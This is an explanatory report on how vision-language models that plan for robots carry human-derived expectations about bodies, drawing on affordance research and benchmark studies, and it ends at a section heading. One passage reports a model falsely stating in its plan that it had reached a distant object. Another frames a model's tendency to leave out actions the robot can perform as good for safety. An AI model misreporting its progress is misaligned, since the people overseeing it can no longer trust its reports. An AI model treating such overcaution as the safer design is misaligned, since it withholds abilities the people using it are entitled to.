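# Hazards of human-derived priors in AI systems with non-human bodies and capabilities

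## What makes an action possible for one body and not for another?

Robots increasingly rely on large AI models to decide what to do next. These models learn most of what they encode about action from text, photographs and video that people made, usually about people doing things. But a robot may have wheels, steel clamps or several arms, so its *embodiment* (the shape, strength, sensors and control system of the body it acts through) does not match the bodies in the training material. An action that is easy and harmless for a person may be impossible or dangerous for the robot. A *human-derived prior* is an expectation about actions and their results that a model has learned from records of human behavior. It becomes a hazard when it holds for people but not for the robot.

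A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text, and engineers often use one to write a robot's plan. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes images and an instruction and produces motor commands. Many robots divide the work between a *planner*, which chooses the next step ("carry the pan to the sink"), and a *controller*, which turns that step into movement of wheels and joints. A planner can therefore choose a sensible step that no controller could carry out with that robot's body.

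### A step, a hot pan and a heavy box

A kitchen might have an 18-centimeter step down to a laundry room, a cast-iron pan just off the flame, and a 25-kilogram box of books on the floor.

An adult walks down a step without thinking about it, reaches for a cloth before touching a hot pan, and lifts a heavy box with bent knees or goes to find help. A small wheeled robot cannot climb the same step and would fall if it drove off the edge. It cannot reach the pan, and it can at best push the box.

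A larger robot, with two arms ending in steel clamps and a heavy wheeled base, has the same trouble with the step. It can pick up the pan without protection, because a handle hot enough to blister a palm does not damage steel. But the clamps have no heat sensors, so they cannot detect that the pan is still hot when the robot holds it out to somebody. The robot may also be able to lift the box by pressing a clamp into each side, provided that the cardboard holds and that 25 kilograms held out in front does not tip the base.

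A model that plans from human records could overestimate the small robot in this kitchen and send it down the step, because people walk down steps. It could also underestimate the two-armed robot and send it to look for an oven cloth, because people need one to hold hot dishes.

### Affordances, for good or ill

In *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book on visual perception, the American psychologist James J. Gibson coined the noun *affordance* for what an environment offers an animal, "either for good or ill." His basic example is the ground, which affords support if it is nearly horizontal, nearly flat, large enough for the animal's size and rigid enough for its weight. A pond supports a water bug but not a horse. A hand can grasp a five-inch cube but not a ten-inch one, and a ledge at an adult's knee height is too high to be a seat for a toddler. In each case, whether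 the action is possible depends on measurements of both the environment and the body.

Gibson's affordances include harms as well as benefits. Fire affords warming and burning, a knife affords cutting and being cut, and a metal object that affords grasping also affords electric shock if it carries a current. The brink of a cliff affords walking along on one side and falling off on the other. Similarly, a hot pan affords both carrying and scalding, so a list of what a robot can do with it is incomplete if it includes only carrying.

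Gibson also distinguished an affordance from anyone's perception of it. An adult may mistake a closed glass door for an open doorway and walk into it. Crawling infants make the opposite mistake on the "visual cliff," a sheet of glass laid over a drop. Many pat the glass and still refuse to cross, although it would hold them.

Psychologists have argued ever since about what an affordance is. Gibson wrote that it is neither an objective property nor a subjective one, "or it is both if you like." Lobo, Heras-Escribano and Travieso (2018), in *The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology*, describe two camps. Michael Turvey and others treat an affordance as a disposition of the environment that complements an ability of the animal. The disposition exists even when nothing triggers it, as salt is soluble whether or not any water is near. Critics reply that a disposition always shows itself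 under the right conditions, whereas an animal can stumble on a step it is able to climb. Anthony Chemero and others therefore place the affordance in the relation between animal and environment. Malo and Prié (2024), in *Reaching conceptual stability by re-articulating empirical and theoretical work on affordances*, question how this view can explain learning a new ability if people cannot perceive the affordance that supports it until they have the ability. They find no consensus and propose that researchers at least share the minimal definition "action possibilities."

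An affordance, as this report uses the term, is an action that an environment makes possible for a particular body. People still disagree about whether the action must also be perceptible. In the comments under *The Theory of Affordances (Gibson, 1979, Chapter 8)* (2026), a psychology blog's rereading of the chapter, one side holds that a possibility nobody can perceive is not an affordance. The other side answers that animals perceive only some of the affordances around them. The second usage is more helpful for machines because the dangers that a robot's sensors miss need a name as much as the ones they detect. Both sides agree that affordances vary with the body, so the rest of the dispute can stay open here.

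### Measuring the step against the leg

William Warren turned this idea into a measurement in 1984. As Lobo and colleagues describe the study, he sorted participants into a short group and a tall group, placed steps of different heights in front of them and asked whether they could climb each one. He took as a person's limit the height that the person called climbable half of the time. Tall participants accepted higher steps, as anyone would guess. When Warren divided each limit by leg length, the difference between the groups disappeared: people judged a step climbable up to about 0.88 of the length of their own legs. (He got leg length by subtracting sitting height from standing height, according to OUHSC's *Climbability*, a short teaching page.)

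The figure has a mechanical basis. Warren's model gives the critical riser height as

R = L + U − K

where L is the length of the whole leg, U of the upper leg and K of the lower leg. The hip of the standing leg is at height L. Swing the other thigh up as far as it will go and the knee is at L + U; the lower leg then hangs down from the knee by K, and that is as high as the foot gets. For a person with legs of 90 centimeters, of which 39.6 are thigh, the limit comes to 90 + 39.6 − 50.4 = 79.2 centimeters, or 0.88 of leg length. Warren also found that the riser height people preferred by eye matched the height at which climbing cost them the least energy.

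Even for people, leg length alone does not determine how high a step someone can climb. Older adults have weaker legs, so predicting their limit requires measuring strength as well as leg length. Still, the kitchen step is only 0.2 times the length of a 90-centimeter leg, well below nearly everyone's limit.

The same kind of ratio works for the small wheeled robot, with wheel radius in place of leg length. The figures that follow are invented for illustration. Suppose that the wheels are rigid, with a radius r of 10 centimeters, that the driven rear pair pushes an undriven front pair against a step of height h, and that both pairs carry the same load. To climb, the front wheels must pivot over the edge of the step. The push acts through the axle, at a height r − h above that edge, while the load acts at a horizontal distance of √(r² − (r − h)²) from it. The push can be no greater than the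 rear wheels' grip, which is the friction coefficient μ times their load. Setting the two turning effects equal, and ignoring any shift of weight during the climb, gives the highest climbable step:

h / r = 1 − 1 / √(1 + μ²)

On a floor with good grip (μ = 0.8), the ratio is about 0.22, so the robot can climb 2.2 centimeters, perhaps enough for a door sill or the edge of a thick rug. The kitchen step is 1.8 times the wheel radius, roughly eight times the limit. Applying Warren's ratio of 0.88 to the wheel radius would give a limit of 8.8 centimeters, four times too high, because that ratio depends on how hips and knees bend.

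The calculation also shows that much of a robot's limit can be invisible. On a slippery floor (μ = 0.4), the same robot manages about 0.7 centimeters, though the step looks much the same in a photograph. The author's replies under *The Theory of Affordances (Gibson, 1979, Chapter 8)* give changes in friction, such as those people encounter on ice, as a favorite example of something that affects action but provides no information in advance.

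### What happens when the body changes

A person's physical limits change as their body changes. Franchak and Adolph (2014), in *Affordances as Probabilistic Functions*, report measurements of a woman squeezing through doorways during her pregnancy and after the birth. The narrowest opening she could fit through widened as her torso grew and narrowed again afterwards. It was always somewhat smaller than her torso at rest, because a body compresses in motion, so her torso size alone would have overestimated the opening she needed at every visit.

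Judgment can lag behind such changes. Leonard Mark showed this in 1987 by fixing ten-centimeter blocks under people's feet and asking them to judge the highest seat they could sit on and the highest step they could climb. The blocks raised the highest usable seat by ten centimeters, because they effectively lengthened the legs, but left the highest climbable step unchanged, because the raised foot also had a block under it. At first people set the seat too low and the step too high. Their judgments improved over the session, although nobody had practiced sitting or climbing while wearing the blocks. Mark proposed that people gauge the height of a surface against their eye height, which the blocks had also raised, and that they needed time to adjust that scale.

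Infants go through a more drastic version when they change from one way of moving to another. In *Specificity of Learning*, the developmental psychologist Karen Adolph (2000) put 19 nine-month-olds at the edge of a gap 76 centimeters deep, with no glass over it and an experimenter alongside to catch them. In a single session, each infant reached for toys across the gap both while sitting, which they had practiced for an average of 104 days, and while crawling, which they had practiced for an average of 45. Adolph varied the gap's width from 0 to 90 centimeters to find each infant's limit in each posture, which was the widest gap the infant managed on two tries out of three. The limits averaged 26.6 centimeters for sitting and 10.1 for crawling.

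At gaps beyond their limit, infants fell on 19 percent of trials while sitting and 61 percent while crawling. Six of the 19 infants tried every gap while crawling, including the 90-centimeter one, though they judged gaps finely while sitting. Infants learned very little from falling. When Adolph offered the same gap again right after a fall, they tried it on 88 percent of trials.

Adolph argues that the infants had not simply learned to rely on the adult, because they leaned out to test their balance equally often in both postures, which a child who treated falling as a game would have little reason to do. *Decisions at the Brink*, a later paper on infants and drop-offs, adds that infants become more cautious with repeated testing. Adolph's explanation is that each posture is a separate control problem. A sitting body pivots at the hips, a crawling one at the wrists and a walking one at the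 ankles, and each posture uses different muscles to recover balance and gives a different view of the ground. For the purpose of judging a gap, an infant therefore has a different body in each posture, even though the limbs are the same. The definition of embodiment has to include the control system for this reason, since a robot with new control software may have new limits even if its hardware is unchanged.

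Adolph had found a similar result for the change from crawling to walking in a study published in 1997. She followed infants on an adjustable slope of 0 to 36 degrees. In their first weeks of crawling, they plunged headfirst down slopes far too steep for them. By their last weeks of crawling, they crawled down the safe slopes and slid down or avoided the risky ones. When they began to walk, they tried to walk down the same risky slopes. Their errors fell again with practice, but no faster than they had during crawling. Kari Kretch and Adolph later repeated the comparison on an adjustable cliff of up to 90 centimeters, in a study summarized by the Society for Research in Child Development (SRCD). Experienced crawlers refused the high drops, while novice walkers tried to walk over the edge even at 90 centimeters.

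*The role of locomotion in psychological development* sets out a rival, less specific account of learning, in which experience of moving around produces a general wariness of heights. This fits some older evidence from the visual cliff, where 35 percent of infants with 11 days of crawling experience avoided the drop, compared with 65 percent of those with 41 days. More recent data are harder to reconcile with Adolph's results. Researchers followed 25 infants at a real drop-off and at a water-filled one, testing them as crawlers with about three months' practice and as walkers with about three weeks'. The infants avoided falling as crawlers and did no worse as walkers. Those with more crawling experience were better at avoiding falls, even once they were walking.

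So "no transfer" is probably too strong as a general rule. Some caution seems to carry over from crawling to walking, at least in infants who crawled for long enough, though new walkers still have to recalibrate. How much carries over is unsettled, which is reason enough to test a model's caution again after putting it into a new body.

### Success and harm as separate tests

Warren's threshold of 0.88 divides steps into possible and impossible, but real performance doesn't change so sharply. Franchak and Adolph propose replacing the threshold with a curve that gives the probability of success at every size of step, slope or opening. They fitted such curves to two people walking through doorways without turning their shoulders. A narrow-shouldered woman succeeded half the time at 46.6 centimeters and a broad-shouldered man at 55.2, and his results varied more from try to try. At 50 centimeters,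 her probability of success is close to one and his is close to zero.

Whether to attempt an action depends on the consequences of failure as well as the probability of success. Franchak and Adolph point out that a 50 percent chance of success may be acceptable if failing means getting wedged in a doorway, but unacceptable if it means a fall. In line with this, 17-month-olds, college students and adults over 65 all leave themselves more room on a ledge than in a doorway.

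Two quantities capture this. For an action a, an environment e and a body b:

- P(a, e, b) is the probability that b succeeds when it attempts a in e.
- H(a, e, b) is the expected harm of the attempt, to anyone or anything: each possible outcome's harm, multiplied by its probability, and added up.

Harm can follow from success as well as from failure, so

H = P × (average harm when the attempt succeeds) + (1 − P) × (average harm when it fails).

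An action counts as *possible* for a body if P is above some chosen minimum, and as *safe* if H is below some chosen maximum. Suppose success causes no harm, getting stuck in a doorway has a harm score of 1, and falling off a ledge has a harm score of 100. At P = 0.5, the expected harm is 0.5 for the doorway and 50 for the ledge. P would have to rise to 0.995 for the ledge's expected harm to fall to 0.5.

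An *overestimate* is a judgment that an action is possible or safe for a body when it is not. An *underestimate* is the reverse. A human-derived prior in effect supplies P and H for a human body b, so a planner that uses them for a robot can get either value wrong. The table applies these terms to the kitchen, using invented figures. An action counts as possible if P is at least 0.9, and as safe if H is at most 1 on a scale where 100 stands for a serious injury.

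| Attempt | P | H | Possible? | Safe? | Error if judged as for an adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small robot drives down the step, with a child playing below | 0 | 15 | No | No | Overestimate of both |
| Small robot drives slowly against the step from below | 0 | 0.1 | No | Yes | Overestimate of success |
| Clamp robot lifts the hot pan bare, with nobody near | 0.97 | 0.3 | Yes | Yes | Underestimate |
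| Clamp robot hands the pan, handle first, to a person | 0.97 | 20 | Yes | No | Overestimate of safety |

When a person holds out a pan with a bare hand, that is good evidence that the handle is cool enough for someone else to take. Human records are full of such handovers, and the inference is sound for all of them. It fails when a robot holds the pan in a steel clamp, because the clamp can grip a handle hot enough to burn a person. If the robot succeeds in handing over the pan, it burns the person who takes it.

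*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities of success and observed success rates. If a planner assigns a 90 percent chance of success to each of a hundred attempts, about ninety should succeed. Calibration is also specific to a body. The woman's doorway curve is well calibrated for her but would overestimate the man's chance of getting through without hitting the door frame. A *capability self-model* is a system's representation of what it can do, how reliably and under what limits. For a machine, this means estimates of P for its own b.

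Engineers often change the body on purpose. *Cross-embodiment learning* means training one model on data from several bodies, or moving a skill from one body to another. *Retargeting* converts recorded human motion into motion for a robot with different proportions and joints. The *embodiment gap* is the set of problems that remain to be solved before a reused model, representation or dataset can work for a particular body.

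Enough repeated trials can provide an estimate of P for the new body. Franchak and Adolph note that two attempts can only yield a success rate of 0, 50 or 100 percent, which is too coarse to estimate a true rate of 20 percent. H is harder to estimate because the trials would have to include accidents, and because someone must first decide how bad a burned hand is compared with a broken plate.

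## What do models learn about bodies from human data?

Models acquire human-derived priors through prediction. During training, a model receives the start of a record, such as an image or the first half of a recipe, and the training procedure adjusts the model to give more probability to what followed. After billions of examples, the model roughly reproduces how often each action follows each kind of scene. People mostly attempt what works and avoid what hurts, so these frequencies are a reasonable guide to P and H for a human body. Whether they are any guide for a robot depends on how well the model separates records about different bodies.

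### An average over bodies

Let o stand for everything the model receives (the image, the instruction and any earlier text), a for an action and b for a body. A model that predicted its training records perfectly would give each action the probability

p(a | o) = Σ_b p(a | o, b) p(b | o)

The term p(a | o, b) is how often a body of kind b takes action a in scene o. The weight p(b | o) is the share of records of that scene that are about b, and the sum runs over every kind of body in the data. The formula follows from the rules of probability, so it holds whether or not the model has anything like an internal list of bodies. Real models only approximate it, and later training can move them away from it.

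In an invented example with the same 18-centimeter kitchen step, 98 percent of the records of such scenes are about walking people and 2 percent are about small wheeled machines. People go down the step in 95 percent of the records about them, and machines do in 5 percent of theirs. The average across all the records is 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05, or about 0.93, which is close to the 0.95 for people alone.

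Now suppose an engineer adds the line "You are a small wheeled robot" to the prompt. Bayes' rule multiplies each body's weight by how often such a line appears in records about that body, then rescales the weights to add up to one. Human-like bodies keep some weight because people also write about robots that walk, talk and climb stairs, especially in fiction, so such lines appear in those records too. The table shows how far the line shifts the average, depending on how much more common it is in records about wheeled machines than in records about human-like bodies. The last column covers the case where the model has learned the wrong figure for wheeled machines. A model may have few records of wheeled machines at steps, and if many of those are cartoons in which the robot hops down, the learned figure might be 40 percent instead of 5.

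| How common the line is for wheeled machines | Weight on wheeled machines | Probability of going down (learned figure 5%) | Probability of going down (learned figure 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No line in the prompt | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| 50 times as common | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 times as common | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| Found only there | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

A clearer description improves the weights but doesn't correct a wrong figure in the last column. Even with all the weight on the right body, the model would still mispredict what that body does.

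Models start out giving so much weight to the human body partly because people rarely mention bodies. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) examines what people leave out when they describe images. Someone posting a photo from a stadium, for example, writes "at the game today!" rather than counting the crowd or describing who is standing behind what. Kamath and colleagues estimate that only about 0.1 percent of captions in LAION, a huge collection of images and text from the web, express a spatial relation visible in the image, and about 0.1 percent express a negation. They did not count mentions of bodies, but the same habit should apply, since people don't usually caption a photo of a cook by saying that the cook has knees. The lack of negations also matters because a body's limits are mostly things it cannot do. Larger models and datasets did not make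 up for what people omit, but asking annotators for the missing information did help.

Some evidence also suggests that models underuse information that conflicts with what is usual. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid et al., 2026) tested sixteen vision-language models on 554 pairs of images. One image in each pair was edited to change the number of parts, for example by giving a rabbit four ears. The models averaged 91.6 percent correct on the ordinary images and 49.5 percent on the edited ones, where people scored 97.5 percent. In 77 percent of their errors on the edited images, the models gave the usual number. Warning them that some images were altered and telling them to count only what they saw raised their accuracy by only 4.3 points.

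The models wrongly gave the usual number for roughly two thirds of the images with a part removed, but for only 22 to 36 percent of those with a part added. This suggests a risk for robots, many of which lack something people have, such as legs or a sense of heat. However, counting ears is very different from choosing an action, and the warning never gave the true count, whereas a robot description can state the true shape.

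### What the demonstrator felt

Even when a record specifies the body, it can omit the reason for an action. A cook touches a pan handle with a fingertip, then grips it or reaches for a cloth, depending on how hot it is. Someone lifting a box feels its weight in the first centimeter of the lift and changes stance, and someone holding a wet glass feels it slip and squeezes harder. Video shows the cloth, the change of stance and perhaps the tighter grip, but not the heat, weight or slip that the person felt.

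A model that copies such records faces two problems. The first is that it cannot match the action to the circumstance. Suppose 30 percent of pans are hot, and people grip the handle bare-handed 99 percent of the time when it is cool and 2 percent of the time when it is hot (the figures are again invented). A model that cannot detect heat would reproduce the overall rate, choosing a bare grip about 70 percent of the time whether the pan is hot or cool.

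The other problem arises after the model has acted. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so every choice in the expert's records leads to the prize. A model trained on these records doesn't know where the prize is and picks a box at random. It then predicts the prize with certainty, though the true chance is one half, because in the records the chosen box always held the prize. The model has treated its own action as evidence about the world, which the paper calls a "delusion".

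In symbols, let θ be the hidden fact. Treating the action as an expert's gives

P(θ | a) ∝ P(a | θ) P(θ)

whereas an action chosen without knowledge of θ should leave the probability where it was:

P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ)

The notation do(a), from the mathematics of causation, marks an action that the system itself set rather than observed.

The same error can cause the two-armed robot's dangerous handover of the hot pan. On the figures above, when a person grips a pan's handle bare-handed, the pan is hot less than 1 percent of the time. A planner that treats the clamp's grip like a person's would give the same estimate for the robot's pan, but the correct probability is still 30 percent.

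Ortega and colleagues extend their argument to language models, where θ is anything the writers knew but left out of the text. The robot's own body can also be such a fact. In the table's second row, the line about wheels lowered the weight on human-like bodies to 49 percent. Suppose the planner then writes "go down the step". A person is 19 times as likely as a wheeled machine to write this, so if the planner treats the sentence as evidence, the weight on human-like bodies rises to about 95 percent and the line about wheels loses most of its effect. Nobody seems to have measured this in a robot planner, but it follows from the same arithmetic, and it suggests repeating the line at every planning step instead of giving it once.

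The damage this error does over time depends on the task. Ortega and colleagues simulated an imitator choosing among five slot machines. The expert it imitated knew the best machine and picked it 60 percent of the time. In the three twenty-round runs they show for each method, the imitator settled on the wrong machine twice when it treated its own past choices as evidence, but was mostly playing the best machine by the end of every run when it treated them as interventions. *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, a 2025 paper on decision-making by language models, reports that some models similarly repeated whichever action was most frequent in their context, even when it earned little. The paper attributes this to pre-training on recorded text and proposes correcting it with reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the results of its own actions.

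More recordings do not solve the problem, because every recording comes from someone who had the missing information. Correcting the learner while it acts can help. In the scheme that Ortega and colleagues propose, the learner makes its own choice, and a teacher who knows the hidden fact then shows it what the right choice would have been. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) proved that a learner that interacts with a teacher or the environment can eventually match the expert's average performance. The result holds if the history of observations eventually reveals the hidden fact and the learner can recover from its early mistakes.

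Weight usually meets both conditions. A robot can raise a box by a centimeter, measure the load on its motors and put the box down again. Slip may meet only the first, since a camera can show that a glass is slipping just before it breaks on the floor. Heat fails the first condition if the robot's clamp has no heat sensor. The robot could carry a thousand pans and get no signal of which were hot, unless it had another source, such as a thermal camera or a person who cries out. Recordings of human-operated robots have the same gap whenever the operator relied on something the robot's sensors missed.

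The problem is small when the scene provides enough information. A pan over flames is hot, and a model that has learned this doesn't need a sense of touch to detect it. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible wherever observations are this informative, which probably includes much housework.

### A boundary at human size

If models average over mostly human records, their judgments about objects should carry some trace of human body size. *Body size as a metric for the affordable world* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2023, *eLife*) looked for this trace, first in people. The researchers showed 528 participants pictures of 24 objects, from apple-sized things to an airplane, and asked which of them allowed each of 14 actions, such as grasping, throwing or sitting. Each object's profile was the percentage of participants who chose it for each action.

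The researchers grouped the objects by size and compared the average profiles of neighboring groups. Most neighbors had similar profiles, with correlations above 0.45, but the correlation dropped to about zero between a group averaging 77 centimeters across and one averaging 146. Comparisons of individual objects put the boundary at roughly 105 to 130 centimeters. People mostly chose hand actions, such as grasping and throwing, for objects below that size and whole-body actions, such as sitting and standing, for larger ones.

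The boundary also moved when people imagined a different body. Feng and colleagues asked new participants to answer as if they were the size of a cat or an elephant, and kept the 100 whose imagined height was clearly outside the human range. The boundary moved down by one size group for participants who imagined being cat-sized. It appeared to move up for those who imagined being elephant-sized, but that shift was not statistically significant (p = 0.099 and 0.069 in the two comparisons).

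The language models received the objects' names instead of pictures. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time, both showed a dip in the same place as people did, though a shallower one. The dip's depth was barely significant for GPT-4 (p = 0.046) and fell just short of significance for GPT-3.5 (p = 0.061). Two smaller and older models, BERT and GPT-2, showed no reliable dip. When the researchers asked GPT-4 how big a body built for it might be, it suggested the size of an average adult, about 168 centimeters tall.

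The journal's editors called the evidence incomplete. One reviewer objected to the small set of objects and actions, and rejected the claim that body size causes the boundary, because different people took part in each condition and the groups may have differed from the start. Another pointed out that writing about actions mostly describes typical human behavior, so the models' dip "may simply reflect those statistics" and is not independent evidence about affordances. This objection weakens the study as a theory of perception but makes the result more relevant to robots, because a pattern learned from descriptions of typical human behavior is a human-derived prior.

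The study gave the cat and elephant instructions only to the human participants, so it cannot show whether instructions would move a model's boundary. The models it tested are also old. The paper first appeared in May 2023, and a weak dip in GPT-4 is poor evidence about the models engineers put into robots in late 2026.

### Cameras, paint and hands

*ENACT* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025), a more recent test, uses a robot's point of view. Its 8,972 questions were built from recordings of a two-armed robot doing 29 household activities in a simulator called BEHAVIOR. Each question starts with an image from the robot's camera. In the *forward* task, the model receives an ordered list of actions, such as the right hand grasping a drill, and has to sort shuffled later images to match. In the *inverse* task, it receives the images in order and has to sort the actions.

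On three-step sequences, GPT-5 ordered 85 percent of neighboring pairs correctly in the forward task and 86 percent in the inverse task. On ten-step sequences, its scores fell to 47 and 55 percent, while people scored between 92 and 98 percent at every length. The models' errors on longer sequences could therefore have many causes besides a bias toward human bodies.

To look for such a bias, Wang and colleagues changed one feature of the robot at a time, mainly using a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, and 300 questions per setting. The results were mixed:

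| Change from the standard robot | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Camera raised 0.5 m above its usual 1.75 m | Forward task down 13 points; inverse task down 6, not significant |
| Camera lowered 0.25 m | No significant change |
| Slightly narrower field of view | No significant change |
| Two wider fields of view, and a fisheye lens | Significantly worse in both tasks (p ≤ 0.01) |
| Robot painted white, in random colors or in a skin tone | No significant change; all differences under 5 points |

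The drop in score with a raised camera fits the averaging formula, since few people see a kitchen from a height of 2.25 meters. The lens results are harder to interpret because a fisheye lens bends straight edges and shrinks objects in the image, which could lower a person's score too. Showing a bias toward human vision would require human scores on the same images. The paint had no effect, even when it made the robot look more like a person. But paint doesn't change the robot's shape or abilities, so we can infer little from this about a body with different abilities.

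The models also handled the right hand better than the left. In the forward task, GPT-5 mini mistook 9.4 percent of left-hand grasps and releases for right-hand ones, and made the opposite mistake 4.7 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues link this to the fact that about 89 percent of people are right-handed. Another possible explanation is that the robot in the recordings may have used its right hand more often. If so, even a model that sorted images at random would put right-hand actions in place of left-hand ones more often than the reverse.

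Models still have difficulty when given a human-shaped body. *HumanCLAW* (Siyao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine VLMs by having them direct a simulated humanoid through 41 houses. Every half second, the model received a camera image and a text history and chose a simple movement, such as a step or a turn, while separate software handled balance. The best model, Gemini 3.1, found its target in 65 percent of episodes and reached it in 42 percent. When the task was to sit on the target, it succeeded 17 percent of the time. Depending on the model, the body collided with something in 35 to 51 percent of steps.

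A human-derived prior should suit this body well, so the failures must have another source, possibly the gap in the records described above. People know where their feet are by feel, so they seldom write it down, and video does not record the feeling. The models also lacked this sense and had only the camera image and the text.

Siyao and colleagues also found that, as the history grew longer, the model sometimes wrote in its planning text that it had reached an object that was still far away. They added a second check that used only a short context. In a trial of 100 episodes, removing this check cut the rate of reaching the target from 27 percent to 2 percent. The model seems to have treated its own sentences as evidence, but the check also caught other mistakes, and longer histories alone did not reduce the rate of reaching the target.

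### Records of other bodies

Human data also contains a great deal about how other bodies move and what they can do, which this account has so far treated as negligible. It includes forklift manuals, films of snakes and octopuses, and reviews of robot vacuum cleaners that got stuck on a rug. Guides for wheelchair users give door widths and ramp slopes, and explain why a single step matters. A model trained on all of this may estimate p(a | o, b) accurately when b has wheels. The only problem would then be the weights the model gives to different bodies, and a clear enough description of the actual body would fix them.

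Some of the evidence supports this view. The models in *CounterCount* did well on ordinary images of 379 subjects, including many animals and vehicles. Even their mistakes on the edited images show that they had learned how many legs or wheels such things usually have. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) goes further and uses language models to predict what happens when a robot hand acts on objects on a table, although this task is about as close to human experience as robot tasks get.

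The cat experiment is perhaps a better argument. Its participants had lived in human bodies all their lives, yet a single instruction shifted their judgments in the right direction. Data from one kind of body evidently doesn't rule out reasoning about another, at least for people and for familiar objects. Feng and colleagues suggest that language models could use the affordances embedded in text if engineers matched them to the machine's build, but they also warn that robots and self-driving cars may be far from human size.

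Knowing about a kind of body is different from knowing about a particular one. The models in *CounterCount* could give the usual number of legs for a dog but failed to recognize that the dog they were shown had three. A robot always has a particular body, often an unusual one. It might have a clamp from a different supplier and a missing sensor that no manual mentions.

The disagreement is about which part of the formula is wrong. If the weights are wrong, errors should fall sharply as the description of the robot gets more complete. If the figures for unusual bodies are wrong, errors should persist however detailed the prompt is, and only data from such bodies will reduce them. *Assessing VLM-Driven Semantic-Affordance Inference for Non-Humanoid Robot Morphologies* (2026) tests models on robots with unusual bodies.

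## Do models overestimate or underestimate what a non-human body can do?

Two research groups tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, which were the latest image-reading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in September 2025. Both groups described robots to the models, showed them pictures and asked what the robots could do with the objects in view. One group, at the University of Bristol, concluded that the models were too cautious, because they often left out actions the robots could perform and seldom included impossible ones. The other, at Google DeepMind, found that even the best model it tested broke the robot's stated limits 38.6 percent of the time. Since both groups tested the same three models, the difference in results probably comes from the tests.

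### Six small cylinders

Jess Jones, Sabine Hauert and Raul Santos-Rodriguez ran the Bristol study, *Assessing VLM-Driven Semantic-Affordance Inference for Non-Humanoid Robot Morphologies*. They started from DOTS, a real robot that drives on the floor, and described it to the models as a cylinder 30 centimeters across and 50 centimeters high. They imagined six versions of it, each with a single ability: scooping, pushing, picking, lifting, cutting or collecting. The scooping robot, for example, could only take objects under 1 kilogram and no wider than 30 centimeters. For comparison, they added a humanoid with two arms, two legs and "the same capabilities as a human."

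The models received images from a robot's point of view and had to list the objects they saw and what the robot could do with each. Some images came from video the researchers filmed with DOTS robots, and the rest from Google's video generator, Veo 3. Human annotators labeled 774 instances of 100 kinds of object, and their labels served as the correct answers. No robot attempted any of the actions, so the study measures how far models agree with people about what these robots can do, and the people may sometimes have been wrong.

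Jones and colleagues scored the agreement with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of correct answers the model gave, FP is the number of answers it gave that the annotators had ruled out, and FN is the number of correct answers it left out. A perfect list scores 1. For the humanoid, Claude scored 0.53, GPT-5 0.51 and Gemini 0.36. For the six cylinders, Gemini did best, with a mean of 0.50.

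The models sometimes did better with a less human body. They identified pushable objects more reliably for the pushing robot, whose prompt mentioned a mechanism for pushing things larger and heavier than itself, than for the humanoid. But Claude's score for picking dropped sharply when the robot was not humanoid. For most robots and objects, the models erred mostly by leaving out objects the robot could handle. Jones and colleagues call this a conservative bias and regard it as good for safety, though it leaves some of the robots' abilities unused.

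Two of the robots didn't fit the pattern. One was a lifting robot that could raise objects "as long as I can get underneath them." It was a cylinder half a meter tall, so it couldn't get under anything lying on the floor. GPT-5 and Claude often listed objects on the floor anyway, but Gemini mostly didn't. This looks like a human-derived prior, since people often lift things off the floor. But the prompt is also a little ambiguous, because a forklift gets underneath things too.

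The cutting robot could cut only paper, plastic or wood, yet all three models tended to add other objects, including golf balls, screwdrivers and paint pots. Jones and colleagues suspect that a poor understanding of materials caused these errors. Some of these answers may instead come from reading the rule too literally, because golf balls have a plastic cover and many screwdrivers have a plastic handle.

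### What a missing answer means

A missing answer in the Bristol study might be an underestimate of the robot, but it might also have other causes.

The humanoid is the clearest example. The annotators used only the labels "push," "pick" and "lift" for it, while the models offered many other human actions, such as throwing a tennis ball or squeezing a stuffed animal. A program scored how close each answer was in meaning to the labels and accepted a match above 0.45. If a model wrote "throw" for the ball and the program found no match for "pick," the ball counted as missed, even though throwing a ball requires holding it first. Jones and colleagues recognize the problem and suggest having people check each answer instead.

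This explanation fits the cylinders less well, because the models suggested far fewer unlabeled actions for them. A model could also overlook an object in a cluttered scene, or give it a name too different from the annotators' name. Construction items scored worse than food and sports equipment, which Jones and colleagues attribute to training data full of people eating and playing sports. Naming may also have contributed, since a tennis ball has one usual name while a metal rod could be called a bar, a pole or a pipe.

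In a preliminary trial, adding a very simple task description raised the cylinders' mean scores by 0.03 to 0.1. The description contained no new information about the body, so at least some of the omissions probably came from not knowing which answers the researchers wanted.

The mix of objects also affects how often a model can overestimate a robot. A model can do so only on objects that the robot cannot handle, and the number of these, according to the annotators' labels, differed greatly between robots. In the table, the figure for cutting is the reported total minus all the other figures.

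| Robot | Instances it can act on, out of 774 | Instances it cannot act on |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 735 | 39 |
| Pick | 533 | 241 |
| Collect | 507 | 267 |
| Scoop | 499 | 275 |
| Cut | 253 | 521 |
| Lift | 11 | 763 |

A model that called everything pushable would be wrong only 39 times. By contrast, the lifting robot could lift only one kind of object, so calling almost any object liftable was an overestimate. The models most overestimated the two robots that offered the most opportunities to do so.

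That doesn't explain everything, because the models had at least 240 opportunities to make such errors with each of picking, collecting and scooping, and still made few. This is decent evidence that a model given a short description of a robot could apply simple limits to everyday objects.

F1 can also be misleading when so few correct answers exist. A model that lists all 11 liftable instances and wrongly adds 50 others scores 22 / 72, or about 0.31, while a model that lists nothing scores 0. A robot that acted on the higher-scoring model's answers would attempt 50 impossible lifts.

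### Pointing under a stated limit

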